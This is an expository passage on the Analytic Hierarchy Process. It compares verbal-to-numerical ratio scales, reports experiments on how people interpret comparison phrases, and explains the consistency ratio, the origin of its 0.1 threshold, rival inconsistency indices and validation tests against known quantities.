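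This overstates the difficulty for real users, since most of the 24 million matrices contain answers that no sensible person would give. A fairer measure is how often someone who has given the minimum number of answers can complete the matrix without contradiction. With three items, 85 of the 289 possible pairs of answers allow a consistent third answer on the scale. With four items, 353 of the 4,913 possible sets of three answers linking them, or 7 percent, can be completed consistently. The scale therefore causes some inconsistency even when the person's judgement is clear.

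### Other ways of turning words into numbers

Salo and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the Measurement of Preferences in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, show that a ceiling and discrete steps have undesirable effects on any ratio scale. Other scales can still place the steps differently. In the formulas below, x is the grade from 1 to 9 and c is the ratio that goes into the matrix:

| Phrase | Saaty: c = x | Geometric: c = 2^(x−1) | Ma–Zheng: c = 9/(10−x) | Balanced: c = (9+x)/(11−x) |
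|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | 3 | 4 | 1.29 | 1.50 |
| Strong | 5 | 16 | 1.80 | 2.33 |
| Very strong | 7 | 64 | 3 | 4 |
| Extreme | 9 | 256 | 9 | 9 |

Lootsma's geometric scale multiplies the ratio by a constant factor at each grade. The version in the table uses a factor of 2, but smaller factors are possible. The scale's advantage is that multiplying two ratios adds their grades. If A is four steps above "equal" compared with B, and B is four steps above "equal" compared with C, then A should be eight steps above "equal" compared with C, since 16 × 16 = 256. The product of two answers is therefore always on the scale unless it goes past the end, and 217 of the 289 possible pairs of answers allow a consistent third answer.

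Ma and Zheng proposed their scale, also called the inverse linear scale, in 1991. It spaces the reciprocals evenly, at 1, 8/9, 7/9 and down to 1/9. Most of its values are small, and they rise steeply only in the last few grades.

Salo and Hämäläinen designed the balanced scale to space priorities evenly. With two items, a ratio of c gives the more important item a priority of c/(1 + c). On Saaty's scale, moving from 1 to 2 raises this priority from 50 to 67 percent, but moving from 8 to 9 raises it only from 89 to 90 percent. The balanced scale starts from priorities of 50, 55, 60 and so on up to 90 percent and calculates the ratios from them. Goepel points out that this spacing is even only for two items. If a person rates one of seven criteria "strongly" more important than the rest, that criterion gets 45 percent on Saaty's scale and 28 percent on the balanced scale. Goepel's corrected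 formula, which accounts for the number of items, gives 37 percent.

Researchers have proposed several other scales. Harker and Vargas tested the square and the square root of Saaty's numbers in 1987 and preferred the original. Ishizaka, Balkenborg and Kaplan, in *Influence of aggregation and measurement scale on ranking a compromise alternative*, object that Harker and Vargas relied on one simple example. They propose a logarithmic scale because they found that the existing scales put compromise options at a disadvantage.

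### The same answers under four scales

Suppose someone judges A strongly more important than B, B strongly more important than C, and A extremely more important than C. The table shows what each scale makes of these three answers:

| Scale | Priority of A | Priority of B | Priority of C | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saaty | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Geometric | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0 |
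| Ma–Zheng | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Balanced | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The consistency ratio divides the inconsistency of a matrix by the average for randomly filled matrices, and the usual limit is 0.1. The same answers are perfectly consistent on the geometric scale, acceptable on the balanced scale, just over the limit on Saaty's scale and far over it on the Ma–Zheng scale. The direct answer of 9 is too small on Saaty's scale, where the two "strong" answers imply a ratio of 25, but too large on the Ma–Zheng scale, where they imply 3.24.

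Each scale needs its own random average for this calculation. For three items, the averages are 0.52 for Saaty's scale, 4.59 for the geometric scale, 0.21 for the Ma–Zheng scale and 0.27 for the balanced scale. Using Saaty's average for the Ma–Zheng matrix would give 0.11 instead of 0.29. Vrolijk and Huizingh generated 2.4 million random matrices to obtain the averages for three alternative scales.

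A different set of answers puts the scales in a different order. The answers in the fruit example, 2, 3 and 6, correspond to "slight", "moderate" and "strong plus". They are perfectly consistent on Saaty's scale, but the consistency ratio is 0.02 on the geometric scale and 0.05 on the other two.

The scale can also change a decision. The following results come from reading the family's numbers in the school example as the phrases they stand for, converting all of them, and using the geometric mean method throughout:

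| Scale | School A | School B | School C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saaty | 0.37 | **0.38** | 0.25 |
| Geometric | 0.38 | **0.41** | 0.20 |
| Ma–Zheng | **0.41** | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Balanced | **0.42** | 0.29 | 0.30 |

School B falls from first place to last on two of the scales. Its strengths were learning and college preparation, where the family had rated it two or three times as good as the others. The Ma–Zheng scale converts these answers of 2 and 3 to 1.13 and 1.29, so the advantage almost disappears. School A's lead in vocational training came from answers of 9 and 7, which become 9 and 3, so its lead there remains large.

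### What people mean by the words

Research on probability phrases gives reason to doubt any fixed table for converting words to numbers. Huizingh and Vrolijk (1996), in *A Comparison of Verbal and Numerical Judgements in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, cite a study of medical decisions in which readings of "very likely" ranged from 30 to 99 percent. They also found evidence that each person uses such phrases fairly consistently, so most of the variation is between people.

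Pöyhönen, Hämäläinen and Salo (1997), in *An Experiment on the Numerical Modelling of Verbal Ratio Statements*, tested the kind of verbal phrase AHP uses. Subjects adjusted the heights of bars on a screen until the bars matched a verbal statement, and also used the phrases to compare the areas of different shapes. The meaning of a phrase varied from one person to the next. It also depended on which items were in the set. This is a more serious problem for AHP, because one person may then mean different ratios by "strongly" in two matrices of the same hierarchy. Other scales gave more accurate estimates than 1 to 9 and made the matrices less inconsistent.

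Cavallo and Ishizaka tested eight scales on 66 architecture students in Naples. The students compared cities' distances from Naples in three sets: four cities in the surrounding region, five in Italy and five in Europe. For each pair, they chose the farther city and a phrase for how much farther it was. The researchers dropped 14 students who had picked a wrong city, converted the other 52 students' phrases into numbers using each scale, and measured the average factor by which the results differed from the true distance ratios.

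| | Region | Italy | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest true ratio | 2.1 | 3.5 | 12.4 |
| Average error factor, Saaty | 2.14 | 2.77 | 2.27 |
| Average error factor, Ma–Zheng | 1.20 | 1.41 | 1.80 |
| Students best fitted by Saaty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Students best fitted by Ma–Zheng | 28 | 28 | 37 |

The Ma–Zheng scale was the best fit for the most students in every set, and Saaty's was the best fit for none. The square-root scale, which runs only from 1 to 3, came second in the first two sets and had a slightly lower average error than Ma–Zheng for Italy. The geometric scale and the squares of Saaty's numbers did much worse than Saaty's scale, with average errors between 4 and 14. So the scale with the best consistency ratio in the example above was among the least accurate here.

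The choice of cities explains part of this result. Of the 26 true ratios in the three sets, 17 were below 2, where Saaty's scale offers no value except 1. A student who wanted to say that one city was slightly farther away than another could not avoid a large error on that scale. The students also had the distances in front of them, so the experiment tested how they use the words, not how well they judge distance. Even so, it is hard to defend 3 as the meaning of "weakly" or "moderately" more. Among the regional cities, the largest ratio was 2.1, and Saaty's scale overstated the ratios by a factor of two on average.

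Because of such results, some researchers give each person a separate scale. Dong and colleagues, and Liang and colleagues, choose the scale that makes the person's matrix as consistent as possible. Cavallo and Ishizaka call this questionable, because inconsistency can also come from mistakes, distraction or lack of information. In the three-item example, this method would select the geometric scale and give A 94 percent of the weight, with no evidence that the person meant anything so extreme.

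Another approach is to have people first describe known quantities, such as the areas of shapes, and derive each person's scale from the answers. This at least uses outside evidence. But if the meaning of a phrase depends on the items being compared, as Pöyhönen and colleagues found, a scale derived from triangles and circles may not apply when people compare schools.

### Words, numbers or bars

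Users can avoid the conversion from words to numbers by giving numbers directly. Huizingh and Vrolijk compared the two methods with 180 students in Groningen who were choosing a room to rent; 89 answered in words and 91 in numbers. The students compared levels of rent, floor area, location, type of house and facilities, and then compared these five criteria with each other. In separate tasks, they divided 100 points among four rooms and rated 25 others from 0 to 100, so that the researchers could check AHP's predictions against these points and ratings.

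The two modes predicted these choices about equally well. In the task with four rooms, the numerical mode identified the student's favourite in 53 percent of cases and the verbal mode in 47 percent. With 25 rooms, the figures were 49 and 51 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the two modes produced similar weights for the criteria.

The verbal mode spread the priorities further apart than the numerical mode. For location, the gap between the best and worst levels was 0.59 when people answered in words and 0.50 when they answered in numbers, and the verbal gap was significantly wider for all five criteria. Huizingh and Vrolijk conclude that Saaty's table exaggerates people's preferences, but that the convenience of words may be worth a small loss of accuracy.

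Millet's experiment with the five shapes compared more modes. According to Wedley, the students estimated the areas directly, with several adjustable bars at once, with pairs of bars, with numerical comparisons and with verbal comparisons. Numerical and verbal comparisons were the most accurate, but the students found them difficult and slow. The bars were easier to use. Millet suggested matching the mode to the person, because some people seemed to do better with words and others with numbers.

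Millet's result is consistent with the evidence against Saaty's table, because he compared ways of asking, while Pöyhönen and colleagues and Cavallo and Ishizaka compared ways of converting the answers. Verbal comparisons can be more accurate than quick estimates with bars but less accurate than they would be with a better table. Wedley proposes combining the modes. Users drag a bar while the screen shows both the phrase and the number, so they can see what number "strongly" will stand for in the calculation.

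### Do stated ratios behave like ratios?

Using numbers avoids having to interpret phrases, but a person who says "three times" may not be reporting a ratio of three. S. S. Stevens, whose magnitude estimation the first section described, treated such answers as measurements. Bernasconi, Choirat and Seri (2010), in *The Analytic Hierarchy Process and the Theory of Measurement*, examine this assumption using later work by the mathematical psychologists Louis Narens and Duncan Luce.

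Narens showed that researchers can take people's numbers at face value only if the numbers multiply correctly, as they do in a consistent matrix. Two experiments on loudness found that people violate this condition. In the same experiments, when people doubled a sound's loudness and then tripled it, they reached the same loudness as when they tripled it first, but not the loudness they called "six times" the original. This weaker regularity suggests that people do perceive ratios but report them with systematically distorted numbers.

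Bernasconi and colleagues therefore add a distortion to the usual model of a judgement:

a_ij = W⁻¹(w_i / w_j) × e_ij

Here w_i / w_j is the ratio the person perceives, e_ij is a random error, and W⁻¹ is the person's own rule for turning perceived ratios into stated numbers. In standard AHP, W⁻¹ leaves the perceived ratio unchanged. To estimate W⁻¹, they assume that the logarithm of the stated number is z + βz³ plus the error, where z is the logarithm of the perceived ratio. If β is zero, there is no distortion, and if it is negative, the person understates ratios, especially large ones.

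For example, with β = −0.05, perceived ratios of 2, 3 and 6 come out as 2.0, 2.8 and 4.5. The first two answers imply 5.5 for the third, so the matrix is inconsistent even though the person made no random error.

In the experiment, 69 economics students in Italy compared the distances from Milan to Turin, Venice, Rome, Naples and Palermo, using whole numbers from 1 to 9. They earned more money for better estimates. The largest true ratio was 7.1, within the scale's limit of 9. For 47 students, Bernasconi and colleagues could reject the assumption that the numbers were undistorted. Most students understated the ratios, especially the larger ones, and only four tended to overstate them. This distortion caused more of the inconsistency than random error did. Rounding to whole numbers probably doesn't explain the distortion, because an earlier experiment in which people could use any number gave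 similar results.

This distortion weakens the case for extra comparisons, which average out only random errors. Neither the eigenvector method nor the geometric mean method corrects for it. Bernasconi and colleagues suggest either estimating each person's distortion and removing it, or warning people that they tend to understate large ratios.

The result also means that numerical answers are not a neutral standard for judging verbal ones. Huizingh and Vrolijk took the wider spread of the verbal answers as a sign that the table exaggerates, but part of the difference may arise because people understate when they answer in numbers.

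All the evidence on distorted ratios comes from loudness and distance, which have a natural zero. It is less clear what it means for one school to be three times as good as another, because nobody has defined a school with zero quality. Salo and Hämäläinen argue that such judgments make sense only as comparisons of differences in preference between pairs of options. On that view, the question must include a reference point for the answer to be meaningful on any scale.

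### What the choice of scale can change

All the scales in the tables above keep the phrases in the same order, so switching between them can't change which of two items is rated higher in a single comparison. It also can't reverse the order of two items in a matrix if one does at least as well as the other in every comparison, including the one between them. On any scale, each number in that item's row is then at least as large as the corresponding number in the other's row, so both methods of calculating priorities give it at least as high a priority. If an option has this advantage over another under every criterion, it also ranks at least as high overall.

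In other cases, including the family's decision, the ranking depends on how much a few large advantages count against several small ones, and this differs from scale to scale. The evidence does not single out one correct conversion, so the verbal answers alone do not support a ranking that changes under another plausible scale. Users can check for this by repeating the calculation with other scales, which requires no new judgements. Goepel notes that where measurements such as prices or distances exist, AHP can use their ratios directly and needs no scale.

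A lower consistency ratio doesn't show that a scale is better. The person's answers stay the same when they are converted to another scale, so their judgement can't have improved. The ratio may fall because the products of the new scale's values are more often on the scale, as with the geometric scale, or because the new values happen to suit one person's pattern of answers. A scale that turned every phrase into 1 would remove even the underlying inconsistency, but it would also give every item the same priority. To show that a scale is better, researchers need evidence from outside the matrix, such as known distances or the choices people make when they see the options.

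## What does the consistency ratio measure, and why is the limit 0.1?

The consistency ratio (CR) of a comparison matrix is based on how far λmax, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, exceeds the number of items n. The usual advice is to revise the judgements if the CR is above 0.1.

### Why λmax is never below n

Take any judgement and divide it by the ratio of the two items' priorities:

e_ij = a_ij × w_j / w_i

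The result, e_ij, is 1 if the judgement a_ij agrees with the priorities and 2 if the judgement is twice as large as they imply. Since a_ji = 1/a_ij, it follows that e_ji = 1/e_ij.

The eigenvector equation for row i is a_i1 w_1 + … + a_in w_n = λmax w_i. Dividing both sides by w_i gives:

e_i1 + e_i2 + … + e_in = λmax

Every row sums to λmax, so the whole table of e's sums to nλmax. The n entries on the diagonal are all 1. The others form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair contributes e_ij + 1/e_ij to the total.

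A positive number plus its reciprocal is never less than 2, because x + 1/x − 2 = (x − 1)²/x, which is zero when x = 1 and positive otherwise. The table therefore adds up to at least n + 2 × n(n − 1)/2 = n², so nλmax ≥ n² and λmax ≥ n. λmax equals n only if every e_ij is 1, which means that every judgement is an exact ratio of priorities and the matrix is consistent.

### From λmax to the consistency ratio

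The consistency index (CI) divides the excess by n − 1:

CI = (λmax − n)/(n − 1)

By the same algebra, CI is half the average of e_ij + 1/e_ij − 2 over all pairs of items. It therefore measures how far the judgements are, on average, from the priorities derived from them. For the four-item matrix in the section on priorities, the calculation looks like this:

| Pair | Judgement | Ratio of priorities | e | e + 1/e − 2 |
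|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 2.26 | 1.33 | 0.081 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 3.93 | 1.02 | 0.000 |
| 1 and 4 | 7 | 9.70 | 0.72 | 0.107 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 1.74 | 1.15 | 0.020 |
| 2 and 4 | 5 | 4.29 | 1.16 | 0.023 |
| 3 and 4 | 3 | 2.47 | 1.22 | 0.038 |

The last column adds up to 0.27. Dividing this by n = 4 gives 0.067, the excess of λmax over 4, and dividing that by 3 gives a CI of 0.022.

The random index (RI) is the average CI of matrices filled at random. To estimate it, researchers draw each entry above the diagonal from the 17 values of Saaty's scale with equal probability, fill in the reciprocals below the diagonal, calculate CI, and repeat this many times. The consistency ratio is CR = CI/RI. With an RI of 0.884 for four items, the example has a CR of 0.025, well under the limit of 0.1. The family's comparison of six school criteria had a λmax of 7.49, a CI of 0.30 and a CR of 0.24,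 which is over the limit.

Published tables of RI differ slightly:

| Items | Saaty | Forman | Ágoston and Csató |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.52 | – |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.884 |
| 5 | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.109 |
| 6 | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.249 |

Saaty's values are the ones Obata and Shiraishi reproduce. Forman's values come from *A Statistical Criterion of Consistency in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, which reports that he used between 17,672 and 77,847 matrices per size. The last column comes from *Inconsistency thresholds for incomplete pairwise comparison matrices* by Ágoston and Csató (2021), who simulated a million matrices for each size and attribute the differences between tables to the simulation method and the number of matrices.

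For three items no simulation is necessary. CI then depends only on t, the factor by which the indirect comparison differs from the direct one:

CI = (t^(1/3) + t^(−1/3) − 2)/2

For three items, there are only 17³ = 4,913 possible matrices, and their average CI is 0.524, so Saaty's value of 0.58 is about 10 percent too high. His values for four or more items are close enough to make little difference.

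### Where the limit came from

Saaty first proposed accepting matrices with a CI of up to 0.1. Obata and Shiraishi write that this figure had no theoretical basis and that it was doubtful whether one limit could suit matrices of every size. Saaty then introduced RI and applied the 0.1 limit to CR instead. This made the rule stricter for small matrices, lowering the CI limit to 0.052 for three items and 0.088 for four, and more lenient for larger ones, raising it to 0.111 for five and 0.145 for nine.

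Comparion's *Inconsistency Ratio*, a help page for AHP software, gives Saaty's reason for the 0.1 limit. People need consistency in everyday life, but they must also allow some inconsistency to learn new things. Saaty suggested that they should be about ten times more consistent than inconsistent, which leads to a ratio of about 0.1.

This argument supports a rough magnitude at best, and 0.05 or 0.2 would fit it almost as well. It also makes the permitted errors seem smaller than they are. For small discrepancies, e + 1/e − 2 is approximately the square of the logarithm of e, so CR behaves like an average of squared errors. An average squared error one tenth as large corresponds to errors about a third as large. With seven items, judgements in a matrix at the limit typically differ from the priorities by a factor of 1.7, compared with 4.5 for an average random matrix.

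Saaty later set stricter limits for small matrices: 0.05 for three items and, depending on the account, between 0.05 and 0.09 for four. At this level, the choice of RI table can determine whether a set of answers passes. Suppose someone rates A twice as high as B, B twice as high as C, and A twice as high as C, although the first two answers imply that A should be rated four times as high as C. The CR is 0.051 with the exact RI, just over the limit for three items, and 0.046 with Saaty's RI.

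Many users exceed the 0.1 limit in practice. BPMSG's *Improving AHP consistency*, a page of advice from an AHP software developer, reports a median CR of 0.16 among nearly 100 respondents in different projects. One in five had a CR above 0.36. The page recommends accepting values up to about 0.2 if the project doesn't need great accuracy. Recalculating the same answers with the balanced scale instead of Saaty's reduced the median CR to 0.06.

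### Does 0.1 mean the same at every size?

One way to test the limit is to see how often random answers pass. Of the 4,913 possible matrices for three items, 1,021 (21 percent) have a CR of 0.1 or less, and 13 percent pass even a stricter limit of 0.05. With the 0.1 limit, the share drops to roughly 3 percent for four items and a quarter of one percent for five, and it is close to zero for larger matrices. Larger random matrices have a higher average CI, and their CIs vary less around it, so very few come near the limit.

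When some comparisons are missing, the chance that random answers pass the consistency check also depends on which ones are missing. In *Refined thresholds for inconsistency*, Ágoston and Csató (2025) tested random sets of answers for four items with two comparisons missing. About 16 percent passed if the missing comparisons had no item in common, and 15 percent if they shared one. They suggest that such differences might cast doubt on the 10 percent rule.

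Critics have concluded from such results that the rule becomes too strict as matrices grow. *Right-left asymmetry of the eigenvector method* makes the same criticism and also calls the rule inflexible. Supporters reply that people don't judge at random, even when they lack information, so the share of random matrices that pass doesn't show whether the limit suits real judgements.

The supporters have a point. A better test is to ask how large a person's errors can be before the matrix fails. Suppose that each answer is the true ratio multiplied by a random error, and let σ² be the average squared logarithm of these errors. Not all of the error is visible in the matrix, because the calculated priorities shift towards the wrong answers. For n items, n − 1 comparisons' worth of error disappears in this way. The visible share is (n − 2)/n, which gives, for small errors:

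CI ≈ σ² × (n − 2)/(2n)

Setting CI to a tenth of RI then shows how much error the rule allows:

| Items | Visible share of the error | Typical error at CR = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | factor of 1.75 |
| 4 | 50% | factor of 1.81 |
| 5 | 60% | factor of 1.84 |
| 7 | 71% | factor of 1.85 |
| 9 | 78% | factor of 1.84 |

These figures are approximate because the formula is less accurate for errors this large. They show that dividing by RI largely removes the effect of the number of items. Under the original rule, with CI limited to 0.1, the permitted error would have fallen from a factor of 2.2 with three items to 1.7 with nine.

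Luck matters more in small matrices. A three-item matrix has only one surplus comparison, so a careless person's errors may happen to cancel out. If the errors are normally distributed and their average square is twice what the limit allows, the person still passes about half the time with three items, but only about 1 percent of the time with nine. A pass is therefore much weaker evidence of careful judgement in a small matrix than in a large one. This is a good reason for stricter limits at three and four items, although they also reject more people who were careful but unlucky.

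### Obata and Shiraishi's test

In July 2026, Obata and Shiraishi tested the effect of size in another way. If someone compares n items, dropping each item in turn gives n smaller matrices of the same person's judgements. Some will be more consistent than the original and some less. Obata and Shiraishi argue that if an index is independent of size, its value for the original matrix should equal the average of its values for the smaller ones. They call this the average-preserving property.

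CI*, an index that Peláez and Lamata proposed in 2003, has this property exactly. It is the average of t + 1/t − 2 over all triads, where t is again the factor between the indirect and the direct comparison. Dropping an item removes every triad that contains it, so each triad remains in n − 3 of the n smaller matrices. All triads therefore count equally in the average CI* of the smaller matrices, just as they do in the CI* of the original matrix.

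The four-item matrix shows how the indices compare. Dropping each item in turn leaves four triads:

| | Full matrix | Average of the four triads |
|---|---|---|
| CI | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| CR | 0.025 | 0.028 |
| CI* | 0.277 | 0.277 |

Obata and Shiraishi then generated 3,000 random matrices for each size from four to seven items. CI was far from average-preserving at four items but came closer as the matrices grew. CR was also not average-preserving at four items but was close from five items on. They conclude that dividing by RI works as intended except at four items.

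Part of the discrepancy at four items probably comes from their RI table, which uses Saaty's 0.58 for three items. With that value, random three-item matrices have an average CR of 0.90 instead of 1, so the smaller matrices look more consistent than they are. The error estimates above also change most at the smallest sizes, so both approaches suggest that a CR of 0.1 means nearly the same thing from five items upwards.

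### Cycles and large errors that pass

Because CR is based on an average, a matrix can pass even though some of its judgements contradict each other badly. In this example, a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 3 | 6 |
| **B** | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| **C** | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| **D** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
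| **E** | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

No set of priorities can agree with this cycle. The eigenvector method gives A, B and C the same priority, 0.29 each. Yet λmax is 5.31, so CI is 0.078 and CR is 0.07, and the matrix passes. On their own, A, B and C would have a CR of 0.48. The comparisons with D and E contain no contradictions, so they bring the average down, but they don't help the person choose between the three best options. With seven items, even a cycle of "moderate" preferences, each rated 3, can pass with a CR of 0.08.

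A single large error can also go unnoticed. Suppose someone rates seven items as equal in every comparison except one, in which A is "extremely" better than B. Comparing A and B through any of the other five items implies that they are equal, but the direct answer is 9. The CR is 0.08, which is below the 0.1 limit. Koczkodaj and colleagues use this kind of matrix to argue against Saaty's index. With enough items, CI falls below any chosen limit however large the one wrong answer is, while the contradictory triads remain as bad as before.

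The wrong answer loses influence as the matrix grows, but it still distorts the weights. With seven items, the geometric mean method makes A 1.9 times as important as B, even though all the other comparisons imply that they are equally important.

Ágoston and Csató reproduce such a matrix from an experiment with university students, in which a participant compared six summer houses. The participant liked house 2 five times as much as house 5, and house 5 three times as much as house 6. These answers imply a ratio of 15 between house 2 and house 6, but the participant's direct answer was 2. The matrix still passes, with a CR of about 0.09.

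Passing the consistency check doesn't settle which option is best, either. *Right-left asymmetry of the eigenvector method* cites a five-item matrix with a CR of 0.082. With the usual eigenvector, the second option leads the first by 0.39 to 0.37. If the comparisons instead record how much less important each item is, the first option leads by 0.41 to 0.36.

### Rival indices

Researchers have proposed many other indices. But *On reducing inconsistency of pairwise comparison matrices below an acceptance threshold* (Bozóki, 2013) notes that only CR had gained a generally used limit in the 35 years since people began applying comparison matrices.

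Waldemar Koczkodaj's index, published in 1993, is the inconsistency of the worst triad in the matrix. For each triad, it divides the smaller of the direct and indirect comparisons by the larger and subtracts the result from 1. If the indirect comparison is 15 and the direct one is 2, the value is 1 − 2/15 = 0.87. Koczkodaj and colleagues recommend a limit of 1/3 for most applications, but they acknowledge that any limit is arbitrary, like the significance level in statistics.

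Koczkodaj's limit of 1/3 means that no indirect comparison may differ from the direct one by more than a factor of 1.5. Bozóki and Rapcsák (2008), in *On Saaty's and Koczkodaj's inconsistencies of pairwise comparison matrices*, showed that for three items each value of Koczkodaj's index corresponds to exactly one value of CR. In that case, Koczkodaj's limit corresponds to a CR of 0.017, so it is much stricter than Saaty's limit of 0.1, which corresponds to a Koczkodaj index of 0.62.

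The geometric consistency index goes with the geometric mean method. It adds up the squared logarithms of the e's, calculated with geometric mean priorities, and divides by the number of surplus comparisons:

GCI = 2/((n − 1)(n − 2)) × Σ (log e_ij)²

The sum covers each pair once and uses natural logarithms. Crawford and Williams proposed the measure, and Aguarón and Moreno-Jiménez set limits for it in *The geometric consistency index* (2003) by matching it to Saaty's CR. The limits are about 0.31 for three items, 0.35 for four and 0.37 for more than four. The approximation in the previous part gives the same figures, because GCI is an estimate of σ². GCI is easier to interpret than CR because it measures the size of a person's errors without reference to random matrices, but its limits have no justification independent of Saaty's rule.

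GCI also has Obata and Shiraishi's average-preserving property. Brunelli, Critch and Fedrizzi (2010) proved in *A note on the proportionality between some consistency indices in the AHP* that GCI is proportional to the average of the squared logarithm of t over triads. Independence of size is therefore not enough to show that CI* is the right index.

The indices give these results for the matrices discussed above:

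| Matrix | CR (limit 0.1) | GCI (limit 0.35 or 0.37) | Worst triad (limit 0.33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-item example | 0.025 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| Five items with a cycle | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Six summer houses | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Seven items, one answer of 9 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.89 |

Every matrix passes on CR and GCI but fails on Koczkodaj's index, which is based on the worst triad. That index detects the cycle and the large errors, but it also rejects the four-item example, whose answers agree completely on the order of the items. In *On Inconsistency Indices and Inconsistency Axioms in Pairwise Comparisons*, Mazurek (2017) explains that indices based on an average take every judgement into account but can hide extreme ones, while an index based on the worst triad ignores changes everywhere else. He suggests a weighted average of the two kinds, with the user choosing the weights.

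A fixed limit on the worst triad also becomes stricter as the matrix grows. Someone whose answers are typically off by 10 percent has about a 2 percent chance of exceeding Koczkodaj's limit in any one triad. Nine items form 84 triads, compared with one for three items, so on average one or two of the 84 will exceed the limit. *Inconsistency in the analytic hierarchy process under data uncertainties* (2026) proposes adjusting the limit to the number of experts who supply judgements, a method that needs more experts for larger matrices.

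The choice of index can matter even more than in these examples. Brunelli (2015), in *Recent advances on inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons*, compared two other indices on 2,000 six-item matrices and found some that one index rated as extremely inconsistent and the other as almost consistent.

Saaty's supporters don't treat a low CR as proof of good judgement. Comparion likens CR to body temperature, where a high reading shows that something is wrong but a normal one doesn't show that the person is healthy.

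They also respond to the complaint that an average can't show where the problem is. In a 2003 article, Saaty proposed listing the e's and reconsidering the judgements furthest from 1. BPMSG's software does this automatically, highlighting the three most inconsistent judgements and showing the answer that would fit best. In the matrix with the cycle, these three judgements form the cycle. For the summer houses, the two largest discrepancies are in the comparisons of house 2 with house 5 and house 5 with house 6, which both belong to the worst triad. In both cases CR is below 0.1, so a user who checks only whether the matrix passes has no reason to look at the list.

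## Are consistent judgements more accurate?

Judgements are consistent if they agree with one another, and accurate if they agree with the facts or, where there are no facts, with what the person would prefer after careful thought. The consistency ratio (CR) is calculated from the answers alone, so it can only measure consistency. In 1977 Saaty called consistency a necessary but not a sufficient condition for good data. It is easy to confirm that consistency is not sufficient, but his own experiments cast some doubt on whether it is necessary.

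### Consistent but wrong

Mulye (1996), in *Inconsistency ratio and prediction*, gives the example of three buildings that are 100, 200 and 400 metres high. Suppose someone judges the second to be twice as high as the first, the third to be three times as high as the second, and the third to be six times as high as the first. These judgements are perfectly consistent, so CR is zero, but the tallest building gets a priority of 0.67 instead of 0.57.

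A steady bias can distort every answer without raising CR. Suppose the true ratios between three criteria are 4, 4 and 16, and a cautious person always reports the square root of the ratio. The answers are 2, 2 and 4, so CR is again zero. The true priorities are 0.76, 0.19 and 0.05, but the calculated ones are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. This error can change a decision, for example if option X has a priority of 0.6 on the first criterion and 0.3 on the other two, and its only rival has the remainder on each. X should win with a score of 0.53, but it loses with 0.47 when the biased weights are used.

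Saaty proved a general version of this result. Consistent answers may reproduce the true values raised to some power, and the matrix alone isn't enough to determine which power. He expected the power to be one when people rely on knowledge rather than their senses. Testing that requires comparing the answers with outside evidence.

Carelessness can produce perfect consistency too. A respondent who answers "equal" to every question gets a CR of zero.

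### Tests with known answers

To check accuracy, Saaty used AHP to estimate quantities he could look up. In one test, an experienced air traveller compared the distances of six cities from Philadelphia. According to *Instructive Examples*, a chapter of Saaty's book on AHP, the traveller thought only about how boring each flight was, not about times or distances.

Some of the answers were far off. The traveller rated London three times as far away as San Francisco, and Tokyo three times as far as Cairo, though both true ratios are about 1.3. The priorities were much better because the other comparisons corrected these errors. This table compares them with the priorities that follow from the traveller's five comparisons with Cairo alone:

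| City | True share of total distance | All 15 comparisons | Five comparisons with Cairo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 0.361 | 0.397 | 0.608 |
| Cairo | 0.278 | 0.263 | 0.203 |
| London | 0.177 | 0.164 | 0.068 |
| San Francisco | 0.132 | 0.116 | 0.068 |
| Chicago | 0.032 | 0.033 | 0.025 |
| Montreal | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.029 |
| **CR** | | **0.07** | **0** |

The five comparisons alone are perfectly consistent but much less accurate than the full set. They wrongly put Montreal farther away than Chicago. Using any of the other five cities as the standard also gives a worse result than the full set.

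Rozann Saaty (2007), in *Validating the Analytic Hierarchy/Network Processes*, collected 13 tests of this kind, and a journal version appeared as Whitaker (2007), *Validation examples of the Analytic Hierarchy Process and Analytic Network Process*. For most of them she reports a compatibility index, which divides each ratio of priorities by the true ratio and averages the results over the whole table. A perfect match gives 1. The last column below converts this index into the typical factor by which a ratio of two priorities was wrong, and adds the same figure for the Philadelphia test:

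| What people compared | Who judged | CR | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of five shapes | One person | 0.003 | factor of 1.1 |
| Brightness of four chairs | Saaty's wife | 0.03 | factor of 1.1 |
| Brightness of four chairs | Saaty's children, aged 5 and 7 | 0.14 | factor of 1.2 |
| Distances of six cities | An air traveller | 0.07 | factor of 1.3 |
| US consumption of seven drinks | An audience of about 30 | 0.02 | factor of 1.4 |
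| Wealth of seven countries | Saaty and a colleague, on a plane | 0.08 | factor of 1.5 |

The judges in the chair experiment stood beside a lamp and compared how brightly it lit four identical chairs at different distances. The correct priorities can be calculated because brightness falls with the square of the distance. The children failed the consistency test, yet their priorities of 0.61, 0.24, 0.10 and 0.05 were close to the correct 0.61, 0.22, 0.11 and 0.06. The audience comparing drinks was far more consistent but less accurate, mainly because it estimated wine's share at nearly twice the true value. Six cases can't establish a correlation between consistency and accuracy, but they show that a matrix can fail the test and still give good priorities.

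### What these tests can show about preferences

Rozann Saaty writes that such exercises are meant to build confidence in judgements for which no objective measure exists. Von Solms (2011), in *Validity of the AHP/ANP*, lists them among supporters' main arguments for the method's validity. The exercises show that ordinary people can express what they know as ratios, and that the calculation recovers this knowledge from imperfect answers.

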